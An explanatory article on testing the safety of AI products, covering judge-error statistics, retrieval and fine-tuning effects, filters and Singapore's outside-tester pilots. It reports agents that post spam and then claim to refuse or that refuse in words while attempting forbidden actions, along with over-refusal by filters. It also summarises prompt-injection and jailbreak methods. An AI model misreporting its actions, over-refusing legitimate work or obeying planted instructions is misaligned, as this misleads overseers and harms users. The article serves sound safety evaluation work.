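Even these intervals are too narrow, because they treat the judge's error rates as known exactly. Suppose the 3% came from 200 acceptable replies, of which the judge wrongly flagged six. Lee and colleagues' formula, which combines both sources of uncertainty, raises the upper limit for the filtered product from 2.5% to about 4%. Most of the uncertainty comes from those 200 replies. With unlimited simulated conversations, the upper limit would still be nearly 4%, so the shop would do better to pay people to grade more replies.

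The 80% reduction is just as sensitive to the false positive rate. If the judge really flags 1% of acceptable replies, the reduction is 57%. If it flags 4%, the filter has removed every defect the test could detect.

Suppose instead that the judge had flagged nothing. If a product fails at a rate *r*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent tests is (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls to 5% when *r* is about 3/*n*. A clean result in 1,000 tests is therefore still compatible with a failure rate of 0.3%, or one in every 333 conversations. To rule out a rate above one in 10,000, the shop would need about 30,000 clean tests, and more if its judge sometimes misses defects. A thousand conversations made from 20 templates may provide much less information than a thousand independent tests, because a product that handles one version of a template well will probably handle the others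 well too.

### What the filter costs honest users

The shop also has to count false refusals, so it runs a set of ordinary requests with the filter off and on. In this invented example, the assistant wrongly refuses 1% of them without the filter and 3% with it.

Because most customers are not making risky requests, an increase of two percentage points in wrongful refusals can affect far more people than an 80% reduction in defects. If 100,000 people use the assistant in a month and 1% of them send messages like those in the risky test set, the filter prevents about 46 defects. It also turns away an additional 1,980 honest customers, or 43 for each defect prevented. The shop might accept this if the defects were leaks of home addresses, but probably not if they were mild rudeness.

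Microsoft published a real comparison of this kind, *One requirement, many failure paths*, in August 2026. The comparison used ASSERT, open-source software released that June, which turns a written requirement into test cases, runs them and grades the results. ASSERT comes from the same line of research as the 2023 pipeline and shares several contributors with it, including Magooda and Wallach. The system tested is a demonstration banking assistant that has to verify authorisation before it opens or changes sensitive records.

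ASSERT found that the assistant performed this check for deposit accounts but not for loans, brokerage accounts or client records, which the developers had added later. The team then ran three versions of the assistant on a fixed set of 72 prompts. The original broke the rule in 8% of cases, and a version with a more defensive system prompt broke it in 6%. A third version, in which ordinary software checked each record's risk label and blocked access to sensitive records, never broke it. None of the three refused a permitted request.

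The difference between 8% and 6% is probably one or two prompts, so the test shows little about the defensive system prompt. By the 3/*n* rule, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 4% after 72 tests without a failure, but the rule is a poor guide to this control because software that checks a label does the same thing every time. Its failures will come from situations that the tests left out. For example, the published code treats a record with no risk label as standard. If the bank added another service and forgot to label its records, those records would pass unchecked, much as the loans did in the original.

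The second requirement was to resist people who claim authority they can't prove. No label separates these requests from honest ones, so the team compared a stricter system prompt with a classifier, a model trained or instructed to sort requests into categories. On 120 new cases, neither version gave in to a forbidden request. But the version with the stricter prompt mishandled 47% of the permitted behaviour, for example by refusing customers with proper authorisation, while the version with the classifier mishandled 27%. A company that measured only forbidden behaviour would have rated the two equally.

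With the classifier, the assistant mishandled 27% of legitimate cases, the same rate as the original assistant. The classifier therefore prevented violations without making service worse, but a bank could hardly launch an assistant with that failure rate. Microsoft described the results as an illustration based on synthetic tests, not an estimate of how often such failures happen in use.

### When the two rates are not comparable

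The shop's calculation assumed that the judge made errors at the same rates with and without the filter. This may not be true, because a filter changes the replies the judge sees. It might replace a long, awkward answer with a short standard refusal, which is easier to grade. If the false positive rate fell from 3% to 2% in the filtered test, the corrected defect rate would be 2.3%, twice the earlier estimate, and the reduction would be 60% instead of 80%.

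*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), by Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, including Wallach and others at Microsoft, gives a more extreme example. Two systems each fail half the time, and the judge grades 80% of replies correctly for both. But its mistakes are mostly false alarms on one system and mostly missed failures on the other, so the measured failure rates are 60% and 46%. The paper also cites a real case in which judges often mistook a distinctive safe response from Anthropic's Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models. It recommends reporting the judge's error rates separately for each system.

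Reusing old error rates can even reverse a comparison. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied two models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on questions from a public benchmark. He measured the judge's quality as sensitivity minus the false positive rate, which is 0.87 for the shop's judge and zero for one that guesses. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. The correction divides by this number, so a small error in it can greatly change the result. When Fiedler applied one model's error rates to both, a corrected estimate ranked the wrong model as more accurate, with high confidence. He recommends grading a sample from each model by hand before trusting a shared correction. The same precaution makes sense when comparing two versions of a product.

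Testers also need to count attempts the same way. Red teams often report an attack success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues found that this usually means the share of harmful goals achieved, not the share of attacks that work, and that the number of attempts allowed for each goal varies widely. In one published comparison, a new attack method scored 89% and an older one 31%, but the new method had 392 attempts at each goal and the older one had one. A request with a 1% chance of succeeding each time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. When Chouldechova's team sent a set of plain requests 50 times each to one of Meta's Llama 2 models, using a setting that makes its replies more varied, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once.

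For the shop, a test of the filter can try each request once, roughly as an ordinary customer would, or fifty times, as a determined fraudster might. Either number works as long as it is the same with the filter off and on.

The test requests may also be unsuitable. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts from another study and found that one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten prompts about political activities. A product that answers most of these prompts may be working properly, and a filter that blocks them would improve the product's score but make it less useful.

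### What the graders are supposed to agree on

All these calculations assume that each reply has one correct grade. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies cases where more than one grade is reasonable. For example, whether a remark is toxic may depend on the reader's culture. If a form allows only "yes" or "no", a person who would accept either must pick one, and a judge that picks the other appears wrong. Across 11 grading tasks and eight commercial models, judges selected the usual way performed up to 30% worse than those selected when people could mark every grade they found reasonable.

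A more precise definition removes some of this ambiguity, though Guerdan and colleagues point out that people can also disagree for principled reasons. Writing the definition takes experts a long time. *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could help turn a broad concept into a detailed specification, using hate-based rhetoric and digital empathy as examples. ASSERT builds on this method. It drafts a specification from the company's written requirement, breaks it into a list of permitted and forbidden behaviours for people to review, and generates test cases from the list.

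Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release in the year to June 2026, according to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026). Experts could not write new templates by hand for each one, which is a practical reason to automate this work.

According to Microsoft's *Turn specs into evals for any agent with ASSERT*, ASSERT covered about 1.2 times as much of the intended behaviour as a comparable in-house method. Its judges typically agreed with people 80–90% of the time, while people agreed with each other about 90% of the time. These results are encouraging for sorting through failures, but 90% agreement is too low to measure how often a rare failure occurs. If the other 10% is mostly false alarms, a product with a true defect rate of 1% will appear to have a rate of about 11%.

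Automation also makes the steps less independent. In 2023, experts wrote the definition and the templates, and models played the user and the judge. With ASSERT, AI also drafts the definition. If the draft omits a type of harm, the test cases will probably omit it too, and the judge will have no rule for flagging it. Human review of the draft is therefore the main chance to catch the omission, but a reviewer is more likely to notice a badly worded rule than a missing one.

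### Retesting after a change

A defect rate applies to one version of a product. A new model may respond differently to the same system prompt, a new tool may create a way to bypass an existing control, and a revised filter may block different customers. Wallach said that her team needed repeatable measurements to compare mitigations before launch and to watch for changes afterwards. Ray's 2024 feature for Microsoft, *Measurement is the key to helping keep AI on track*, described how the team measures a system again once others have built a fix, and how experts regularly compare the automated grades with human ones.

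The testing models change too. If the company replaces its judge with a newer model, the defect rate may change even if the product doesn't, because some models grade more strictly than others. One way to check is to have both judges grade the replies saved from the previous test. Replacing the simulated user causes a similar problem. The simulated user also reacts to what the product writes, so even if its instructions stay the same, it may have quite different conversations with two versions of a product after the first few messages.

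Microsoft advises developers to freeze the test cases while they compare fixes, and to test on cases they did not use to design the fix. If the cases change between tests, a lower defect rate may only mean that the new ones were easier. If a team adjusts its filter until it passes the same 120 cases, the filter may not work much better on other cases. The test set also becomes outdated as policies, tools and customers' habits change, so the company has to add new cases and rerun the old version of the product on them to keep the comparison fair.

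### From test conversations to harm

The 5.7% defect rate applies only to the risky requests that the shop deliberately chose for its test. In the invented month above, 1,000 of the 100,000 customers sent such requests, so the unfiltered assistant would have given about 57 of them a bad reply, less than 0.1% of all customers. The test does not measure defects in replies to the other 99,000. If the shop's estimate of how many customers send risky requests is wrong by a factor of ten, its estimate of bad replies will be too, however carefully it corrects for the judge's errors.

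Magooda and colleagues made the same distinction. They wrote that their defect rates are relative and suited to comparing systems, and that a rate of 0% means only that the system passed every test in the current set. They also warned that the language model simulating users may fail to reproduce how some groups of people write, in which case the test will underestimate harm to those groups.

The test does not measure the effect on the customer. The judge would give a conversation containing an invented refund policy the same score whether the customer ignored the policy or paid to post a television back and never recovered the money.

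## What changes when documents are attached: Bloomberg's experiments

A company choosing a model for its product can read the developer's safety results, but those usually describe the model alone. Researchers at Bloomberg, which sells data, news and software to financial firms, tested whether such results still hold when a product uses retrieval, meaning it gives the model documents to answer from. Retrieval reduces invented facts, and the company can choose the documents. But in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025), most models gave far more unsafe answers with documents than without them, even when the documents were harmless.

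### Eleven models, with and without Wikipedia

An and colleagues took 5,592 harmful questions from public test sets, covering 16 kinds of risk, including malware, misinformation and tailored financial advice. They assumed that no product should answer any of these questions. Eleven models first answered from their own knowledge. A keyword search then picked the five best-matching paragraphs from English Wikipedia for each question, and the models answered again with instructions to use only those paragraphs. Letting them also use their own knowledge made little difference. Llama Guard 2, a model that Meta trained to recognise unsafe text, graded the answers.

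The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers. The third column is an average of the last two, weighted by how often the search returned each kind of document.

| Model | No documents | With documents | Only safe documents | At least one unsafe document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.3% | 9% | 7.8% | 26.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3% | 9% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Phi-3 Medium | 3.5% | 14% | 11.7% | 49.2% |
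| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 8.7% | 22% | 19.9% | 60.3% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 37% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Gemma 7B | 3.4% | 3% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| Zephyr | 38.5% | 39% | 36.7% | 76.9% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.5% | 3% | 2.7% | 11.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.8% | 8% | 6.9% | 34.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 1% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 13% | 11.4% | 38.3% |

Eight of the eleven models became much less safe when documents were attached. Llama 3 8B gave unsafe answers in seven of the 16 risk categories without documents and in all 16 with them, so a company that tested only those seven would have missed the other nine categories.

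Among the other three, Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed at about 1%, and Zephyr, a version of Mistral without its safety training, was already so unsafe that adding documents made little difference. Gemma looked safe mainly because it was poor at reading documents. Given harmless questions along with paragraphs that contained the answers, it refused 22% and answered only 42.5% correctly.

Part of the increase could come from errors by the judge. Models tend to write long answers when they have documents and short refusals when they don't, and the judge may wrongly flag the long answers more often. Wrongly flagging a few per cent of them would account for much of the change in Llama 3 8B, although the researchers also found plainly harmful answers when they read a sample.

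### Were the documents to blame?

The team next checked the paragraphs themselves, counting one as unsafe only if Llama Guard 2 and Llama 3 70B both classified it as unsafe. Only 5.3% of the sets of five contained an unsafe paragraph. Most of these concerned malware, where an article about a famous virus can help answer a question about making one.

Unsafe paragraphs made unsafe answers much more likely, but they were so rare that 82% of Llama 3 8B's unsafe answers came when all the attached paragraphs were safe. Removing every unsafe paragraph from the collection would have lowered the model's overall rate of unsafe answers only from 9.2% to about 8%. A company therefore can't make its assistant safe just by vetting its documents.

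An and colleagues found two patterns in the unsafe answers that came from safe documents. Sometimes the model repurposed harmless information, for example by turning an article about police use of GPS trackers into advice on evading pursuit. At other times it added harmful details from its training, despite the instruction to use only the documents. These examples don't show how often either happens.

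The second pattern is not explained by models generally ignoring the documents. When the researchers asked harmless questions and supplied irrelevant paragraphs, Llama 3 8B answered only 0.3% correctly, so it almost never fell back on its own knowledge. Llama 2 70B answered 21% correctly. Yet documents raised the unsafe rate far more for Llama 3 8B than for Llama 2 70B.

The researchers suspected that the cause was safety training, which teaches models to refuse harmful questions that people ask directly but may not carry over to summarising documents. This is plausible, but they did not test it. They found that a single paragraph could change a model's behaviour and that more paragraphs usually made it worse. This fits their explanation, but it could also mean that long inputs weaken safety whatever they contain.

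### Relevant and irrelevant documents

*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) tested the effect of length separately. Five models with freely available weights answered 346 harmful questions under four conditions: with no documents, with a Wikipedia article that contained the answer, with articles on the same topic that did not contain it, and with random harmless articles.

Every model behaved most safely when given random articles, so added length alone was not the problem. Articles containing the answer led to the most harmful behaviour. Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, gave the correct harmful answer to 6.4% of the questions with no articles, 41.3% with the article containing the answer, 4.3% with related articles and 0.3% with random ones.

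With related articles, the closest match to Bloomberg's safe documents, the results only partly agree with Bloomberg's. Three models were about as safe as without documents, or safer. Phi-4 became slightly less safe, and Qwen 2.5 7B became clearly less safe. In one case, Qwen's answer included a statement that the articles lacked the information, followed by the information itself. The two researchers graded answers by a majority vote of three judges, whose verdicts often differed, but the overall trends were similar under each judge.

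*Relevance as a Vulnerability* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) found a more consistent effect with web pages. Eight open models received 320 harmful requests, with and without a page to fetch and use. On a scale from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance), the average score rose from 1.80 without a page to 2.66 with a relevant one. Even pages with arguments against the harmful behaviour raised it to 2.25, while off-topic pages left it at 1.72. A page on emergency evacuation led one model to write a bomb threat it had previously refused. When the researchers masked words related to the topic, the model refused again.

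The two 2026 studies may have found different results because they asked models for different things. Indira Saravanan and Fraser asked for facts, which an article either contains or lacks, and left out requests to write harmful text. A model can write a threat without information from the page, so a related page may have an effect just by making the request look like ordinary work with a source.

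The effect is smaller in most of the commercial models that Nawal and colleagues tested. Pages opposing the behaviour raised the score by less than 0.1 points for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet, but by 0.61 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. None of these is among the strongest models of late 2026. Indira Saravanan and Fraser did not test any commercial models because submitting the questions to them would have broken the providers' terms of service. They encouraged researchers with internal access to run the test and publish the results.

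### General filters and financial rules

A product maker might accept some unsafe drafts if a filter stopped them from reaching the customer. Bloomberg tested whether filters could do so in a companion paper, *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues, 2025), using rules that matter to investment firms, brokers and the companies that supply their software.

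The paper lists 14 categories of risk. Most companies would list some of them, such as discrimination, offensive language, leaks of personal data and attempts to bypass the product's restrictions. Others depend on financial regulations, which an assistant may break by recommending a stock, suggesting a trading strategy that manipulates a price, revealing information that could move the market, or telling one investor what another has been asking about. The paper leaves two categories open for the laws of a particular country and the needs of a particular product.

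A question such as "Should I buy SPY today?", which refers to a popular investment fund, contains nothing violent or hateful. One widely used industry standard accepts specialised advice if the model adds a disclaimer, but this may not satisfy the rules brokers must follow. General lists can also be too strict. An analyst may have a legitimate reason to ask whether a company has used child labour, and a filter that blocked the subject would make a research tool less useful.

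Gehrmann and colleagues collected their test data during four red-teaming events on question-answering systems that used retrieval. Trained annotators labelled 5,898 requests and 772 replies as unsafe. The team measured how many of these requests and replies were caught by four freely available filters, first with their original instructions and then with the financial categories added. It also tested the filters on 649 ordinary business questions that none of them should flag.

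| Filter | Unsafe requests caught | Unsafe replies caught | Ordinary questions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 7% | 1% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 22% | 12% | 0.2% |
| AEGIS | 17% | 11% | 0.5% |
| ShieldGemma | 10% | 2% | 0% |
| Llama Guard, categories added | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3, categories added | 23% | 13% | 5.2% |
| AEGIS, categories added | 22% | 12% | 0.8% |
| ShieldGemma, categories added | 35% | 25% | 32.8% |

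With its original instructions, the best filter missed 78% of unsafe requests and 88% of unsafe replies. Adding the financial categories helped ShieldGemma most, but it then flagged about a third of ordinary questions. The researchers suspected that the filters had learned their original categories so thoroughly during training that new instructions had little effect.

The filters also did badly on subjects they were designed for. Llama Guard 3's developers reported that it scored 0.94 out of 1 on their own test, using a measure that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. It scored 0.34 on violence, weapons, self-harm and similar subjects in Bloomberg's data.

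These figures may overstate how much a filter would miss in normal use, because the testers were trying to cause failures, and many of their requests tried to bypass restrictions. Some systems' built-in filters had also already stopped certain replies, so the remaining ones may have been harder to catch. But the gap in coverage persisted in the 2026 test by Indira Saravanan and Fraser. A smaller version of ShieldGemma flagged 0.8% of replies about financial crimes, while two other filters flagged 17% and 23% of the same replies.

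### Further training on harmless data

Retrieval leaves the model unchanged, but fine-tuning changes it by training it further on a company's own examples. To show that harmless data can weaken safety training, Goh and colleagues cited *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, which Qi, Zeng and colleagues first released in 2023.

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) summarises several reasons that researchers have since proposed. Safety training may mainly affect the first few words of a reply, or depend on a small part of the network that later training can easily disturb. The choice of training examples also matters. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) examines the conditions under which a model that learns to answer harmless questions it initially refused then starts answering harmful ones. A company that fine-tunes its assistant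 to reduce false refusals would use rather similar data.

The problem also persists in newer kinds of model. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) tested three models that process sound and found that training on harmless data could raise how often they complied with harmful requests from single-digit percentages to as much as 87%. The 87% figure is close to a worst case because the researchers chose training data for its similarity to harmful material. A company training a model on its own returns policy might see a much smaller change, but it would have to repeat its safety tests to find out.

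### System prompts and tools

*Mind the GAP* (2026) tested six leading models in regulated fields and found that rewording the system prompt changed how safely they used tools by 21 to 57 percentage points, depending on the model. Even when the prompt stressed safety, there were 219 cases in which a model refused a request in words but still attempted the forbidden action.

*Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested whether safety instructions could restore refusals lost when models used retrieval. On one set of harmful requests, Llama 3.2 refused 82% on its own, 62% with web search, and 79% once the researchers added the instructions. On another set, GPT-4o mini refused 96% on its own, 85% with Wikipedia, and 76% once the instructions were added. The drop from 85% to 76% could be chance, but it gives no sign that the instructions helped.

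The system prompt no longer seems to matter much when an attacker plants malicious instructions on a web page. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, 2026) tested this attack on models that visited such pages while doing a task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted it in all 24 runs under four system prompts, including one that told it to follow any instructions it saw on a page. In the study's 140 valid multi-step tests, neither Claude nor GPT-5.4 ever followed the planted instructions. But when both models worked as coding assistants, similar attacks hidden in instruction files succeeded up to 100% of the time against Claude and 79% against GPT-5.4. A company therefore cannot safely assume that a model that resists these attacks in a browser will also resist them in its programming tool.

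Harmful requests from the user are a separate problem, and a model can comply with them far more often when it has a browser. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes an experiment by Kumar and colleagues in which GPT-4o complied with 12% of harmful requests in a chat and 74% when it controlled a browser. An agent may also carry out a harmful request and then claim to refuse it. In a test from *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), a browser agent running on GPT-5.1 posted a spam review and then stated that it could not help with spam, so a tester who read only the final message would have recorded a refusal.

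*Tool Specifications Matter* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traced part of this change to the tool specifications. Llama 3.1 8B refused 58% of harmful requests as a chatbot but only 3% as an agent with tools. The researchers measured how clearly the model's internal activity distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.93 in a chat and 0.74 with the full agent setup. A chat as long as the agent setup scored 0.92, so length did not cause the drop.

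Most of the drop came from the descriptions of the tools, which products usually supply in a structured data format. When the researchers rewrote the same descriptions as plain text, the score rose to 0.89. When they kept the format but replaced the meaningful words with nonsense, the score stayed low, at 0.78. The format therefore mattered more than what the tools could do, perhaps because models learn during training to act when given descriptions in that format.

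### Added parts that make a product safer

Pan and colleagues used this finding to build a safeguard. Before the agent acts, the same model reads the tool descriptions as plain text and decides whether the request is safe. Across four models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash, the safeguard raised the average refusal rate for harmful requests from 23.8% to 70.6%. It also cut the success rate of malicious instructions hidden in retrieved material from 25.6% to 2.5%.

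The safeguard also appears to have made the agents worse at handling harmless requests, which the headline figures don't show. Overall accuracy, which counts harmful and harmless requests equally, rose from 60.9% to 79.6%. If refusal is the only correct response to a harmful request, these averages imply that the share of harmless requests the agents handled correctly fell from about 98% to 89%.

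Nawal and colleagues found a similar trade-off with an output filter. With the filter, models that fetched web pages gave harmful replies to 5.1% of harmful requests, compared with 28.7% in the main experiment for models with neither web pages nor a filter. The complete system was therefore safer than the model alone, even though fetching web pages made it less safe. But the filter had a false positive rate of 21–25%, which would make it hard to use in a shop or a bank.

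Retrieval can accidentally protect a model from attacks. An and colleagues used automated methods to find text that would make Llama 3 8B answer questions it normally refused. Most of the attacks that succeeded without documents failed when the researchers added them. Attacks designed with the documents in place worked better, although adding the attack text to a question also changed which documents the search returned. A red team that tests only the model may therefore find attacks that don't work on the product and miss others that do.

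Neumann and Singh argue that parts of an AI system can amplify, dampen or cancel each other's effects, and these experiments include examples of each. Testing models by themselves is still useful for choosing one, because in Bloomberg's tests the safest models without documents were mostly the safest with them. But Qwen 2.5 7B was the third safest of the five models that Indira Saravanan and Fraser tested without documents, and the least safe when the documents contained the answer.

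A company that adds retrieval can test its product on the same harmful questions with no documents, with unrelated documents, and with the documents its search returns. It should also record why the product refused. Some refusals happen because the request is harmful, and others only because the search found nothing useful. The second kind may disappear when the company improves its search or adds documents, so a change meant to make the assistant more helpful could also make it less safe.

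## Singapore's tests of working applications by in-house and outside testers

Government bodies in Singapore have tested products that the public was already using or about to use, whereas Bloomberg's researchers built their own systems to test how retrieval affects a model. The government bodies sometimes used their own staff and sometimes paired other organisations with outside testing firms. Their published accounts describe in detail how such tests work, how long they take and what obstacles arise, but include much less about how the products performed.

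### GovTech's two public chatbots

The Singapore government's technology agency, GovTech, tested two chatbots shortly before they opened to the public. Goh and colleagues, who work there, described the method in 2025. They aimed only to find out whether an ordinary or fairly knowledgeable user could easily get the chatbots to misbehave.

The team first wrote its own list of harms. The list includes undesirable content, such as hate, insults, sexual material, violence, self-harm and crime. It also includes specialised advice (legal, financial or medical), which people may trust too readily when it comes from a government chatbot. Political content is on the list because Singapore's public service has to appear neutral, and even a mild opinion from a chatbot on a parliamentary debate could damage its reputation for neutrality. The team left out more abstract dangers, such as human extinction,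 because they offer little practical guidance for testing a chatbot today.

Not every harm on the list applies to every product. A biology tutor has to discuss medical subjects, so GovTech would not test it for medical advice. The list also divides some harms by severity, so that a product might warn a user who makes a derogatory generalisation about women but immediately ban one who calls for violence.

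The team then collected 1,600 basic prompts. Some are in Singlish, a local form of English that borrows from Malay, Tamil and Chinese dialects, because a model trained mostly on Western text may miss a harmful request in local slang. The team inserted the basic prompts into attack templates to produce 33,600 harder ones, 21 for each original. A template might tell the model to play a character who has no rules, or hide the request in a code. If a chatbot resists the basic prompts but not the harder ones, only users who know such tricks are likely to get harmful responses from it. The harder prompts cover no new subjects, so they also leave out any harm missing from the basic set.

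GovTech treated each chatbot as a black box and graded only its replies. This let the team use the same tests on two differently built products.

Deciding whether a free-text reply is safe is hard, so the team used refusal as a stand-in for safety. A chatbot passed if it declined a harmful prompt. An LLM judge was the best way to recognise refusals because the two chatbots replied quite differently.

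Counting a refusal as safe works only when refusing is the right response. In one of GovTech's political examples, the user asks how new American tariffs will affect them, and many people would want a government chatbot to answer that. In a self-harm example, the user describes a strong breeze and says that one more step would end all suffering. Unless the testers add a stricter rule, "I can't help with that" would count as a safe reply to this user, who may be about to attempt suicide.

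The safety score is the share of prompts that the chatbot handles safely. Goh and colleagues caution that a chatbot with a perfect score can still pose risks, because the test covers a limited set of attacks, the judge makes mistakes and the chatbot may reply differently next time. A chatbot with a poor score could still be launched if other measures, such as a login, make attacks rare. The score doesn't measure usefulness, so false refusals need a separate test.

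Given these cautions, a score is not enough to decide whether to launch. Somebody has to read the failures and judge how much each one matters. Outsiders cannot do this for GovTech's chatbots because the paper gives no scores or failure counts. Goh and colleagues wrote only that the tests found problems early enough for developers to address them, and that people who had worried about the launch became more confident. They had not yet extended the method to long conversations, so it could have missed a fault like Bing Chat's.

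### Seventeen products and their outside testers

GovTech's staff tested GovTech's own products. In February 2025, IMDA and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which required a tester from outside the organisations that had built or deployed the product. The product had to be live or about to go live, and the tester had to examine the whole product, not just the underlying model. Sixteen of the pilot's 17 products were already in use, although seven of those were in beta or open only to selected users.

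According to the AI Verify Foundation, privacy and security rules limited some testers' access to data, system prompts and even the product itself. Participants in 13 of the 17 cases had trouble finding or creating suitable test data. Only five cases used standard benchmarks, because public test sets don't cover company-specific material such as a bank's internal handbook. Deciding what to test took so long that most testers ran only a few hundred test cases.

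The AI Verify Foundation's main recommendations were to concentrate on the risks that matter for the product, expect to have to create test data, check the steps inside the product as well as its final output, and use LLM judges with care. A test at Changi General Hospital shows why those internal steps need checking. The hospital's product summarises colonoscopy and tissue reports and recommends follow-up based on an American guideline (AI Verify Foundation, *Medical Report Summarisation*, 2025).

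A general score for summaries may treat every fact as equally important. A summary with 19 of 20 facts right would then score 95%, even if the mistake was the number of polyps and led to the wrong recommendation for the patient. The tester, SoftServe, therefore added two checks. It compared the facts the product extracted with an expert's list, and it put those facts through the guideline's decision tree to see which recommendation they implied. If the facts are right but the product's recommendation differs from the decision tree's, the error is in the step from facts to advice. Ordinary scripts can run both checks without an LLM judge.

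Two testers checked Changi Airport's chatbot, AskMax, for different problems. AI Verify Foundation's *AskMax* (2025) describes how PRISM Eval, a Paris firm, sent about 27,000 adversarial prompts in six categories, including hate, violence and illegal activities. Its software adjusted the attacks according to the chatbot's replies. Guardrails AI, from San Francisco, simulated realistic customers in about 100 conversations per topic, each several messages long. It checked for invented facts, toxic language and refusals to answer questions that the airport's documents covered. This second test is closer to what travellers would experience, since most of them are not attackers.

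The Foundation describes 100 conversations per topic as statistically robust. That many conversations are enough to find common faults, but by the 3/*n* rule, 100 conversations without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate as high as 3%, which would affect many people at a busy airport.

The pilot's main report also underestimates how many tests it takes to find rare faults. In a guest article in the report, a cofounder of Guardrails AI wrote that catching a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence requires about 10,000 prompts, and IMDA repeats the figure in its Starter Kit. At that failure rate, 10,000 independent prompts would have only a 63% chance of producing at least one failure, and a tester would need about 92,000 for 99.99% confidence.

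IMDA and the Foundation did not ask to see any of the test results, so the pilot cannot show how safe the 17 products were, or whether the outside testers found faults that the deployers' own staff had missed. Not asking probably made it easier to recruit companies, and the organisers wanted to learn about testing rather than rank products.

The pilot's successor, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, opened on 7 July 2025, according to the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). The sandbox has similar limits. Results stay confidential to the deployer and the tester, and taking part does not bring regulatory approval. AI Verify Foundation's *Case Study Compendium* lists 13 cases for 2026, including a legal search engine, a chatbot for children and the job-matching feature on JobStreet.

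### JobStreet's job-matching feature

JobStreet is a recruitment website owned by the SEEK group. When a job seeker opens an advertisement, a language model compares their profile with the job's requirements, explains how well the two match and suggests how to stand out. A false or biased explanation could put people off jobs they are qualified for, or encourage them to apply for unsuitable ones. AI Verify Foundation's *Job Matching with Personalised Insights* describes how AIDX, a testing firm, examined the feature in 2026.

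To protect users' privacy, AIDX used a language model to write profiles of fictional candidates, about 30 for each of three industries: office administration, information technology, and hospitality and tourism. Each profile centred on a particular occupation, and people checked that the profiles were realistic. SEEK then paired the profiles with real job advertisements published in early April.

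For the hallucination test, AIDX used 100 candidates and 900 profiles reworded without changing the candidates' qualifications. To measure factuality, AIDX split each explanation into separate claims and checked each one against the profile and the advertisement. If four of five claims were supported, the score was four out of five. To measure consistency, an LLM judge compared the explanations for different wordings of the same profile. If one version of a receptionist's profile produced encouragement and another a warning, the feature was responding to the wording rather than the person's experience.

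The factuality score doesn't penalise omissions. An explanation that made one correct claim but omitted the candidate's ten years of relevant experience would get full marks. SEEK wanted the explanations to be accurate and to capture critical details, but the published method doesn't score completeness. The Starter Kit recommends measuring both accuracy and completeness.

The bias test was larger, with about 5,000 profiles. AIDX chose 10 to 15 candidates in each industry and reworded each profile ten times. It then made copies that differed in one characteristic, such as race, gender or sexuality, style of English, the prestige of a former employer, or education. An LLM judge measured how much the explanation changed.

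The rewordings matter because a language model's reply can change for trivial reasons. If the explanation for a hotel manager changes as much when AIDX only rephrases the job history as when it alters the candidate's race, the test gives no evidence of racial bias. Testers also have to consider whether a difference is justified. The feature should probably mention a missing degree if the job requires one, but not if the candidate has an equally suitable certificate.

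AIDX based part of this test on Singapore's fair employment guidelines, but did not test five characteristics the guidelines cover: age, religion, nationality, marital status and disability. The Foundation gives no reason for leaving them out. Age seems an important omission, because the dates in a work history can reveal it even if the profile omits it. Good results on race and gender would not show that the feature treats older people fairly.

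AIDX also hid harmful requests and attacks in the candidates' profile summaries, and an LLM judge used a 1-to-5 scale to score how far the feature followed them. AIDX tried each request or attack in only one candidate profile, so the results provided little evidence of whether the same attack would work in a different profile.

The published account contains no scores for these tests. When AIDX inserted harmful content, the feature often continued its task mechanically instead of steering away from the content. AIDX also warned that, in many products, a crash or timeout can look like a deliberate refusal. If a test treats refusal as safe, a product could therefore improve its score by breaking down more often.

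### How independent the tester was

AIDX designed the profiles and graded the explanations, while SEEK prepared the test environment, paired the profiles with advertisements and sent back the output in spreadsheets. The AI Verify Foundation requires the testing partner, rather than the organisers, to run every Sandbox test, but SEEK, the deployer, carried out an essential step in this one.

AIDX was therefore arguably only partly independent. Nothing suggests that SEEK altered the results, but if it had accidentally used a different version of the feature or lost some of the output, AIDX might not have been able to tell from a spreadsheet. As inexpensive precautions, the tester could select the advertisements, check that every profile it sent produced a result, get a record of the model version and system prompt behind each explanation, and repeat a sample of the tests on the public website.

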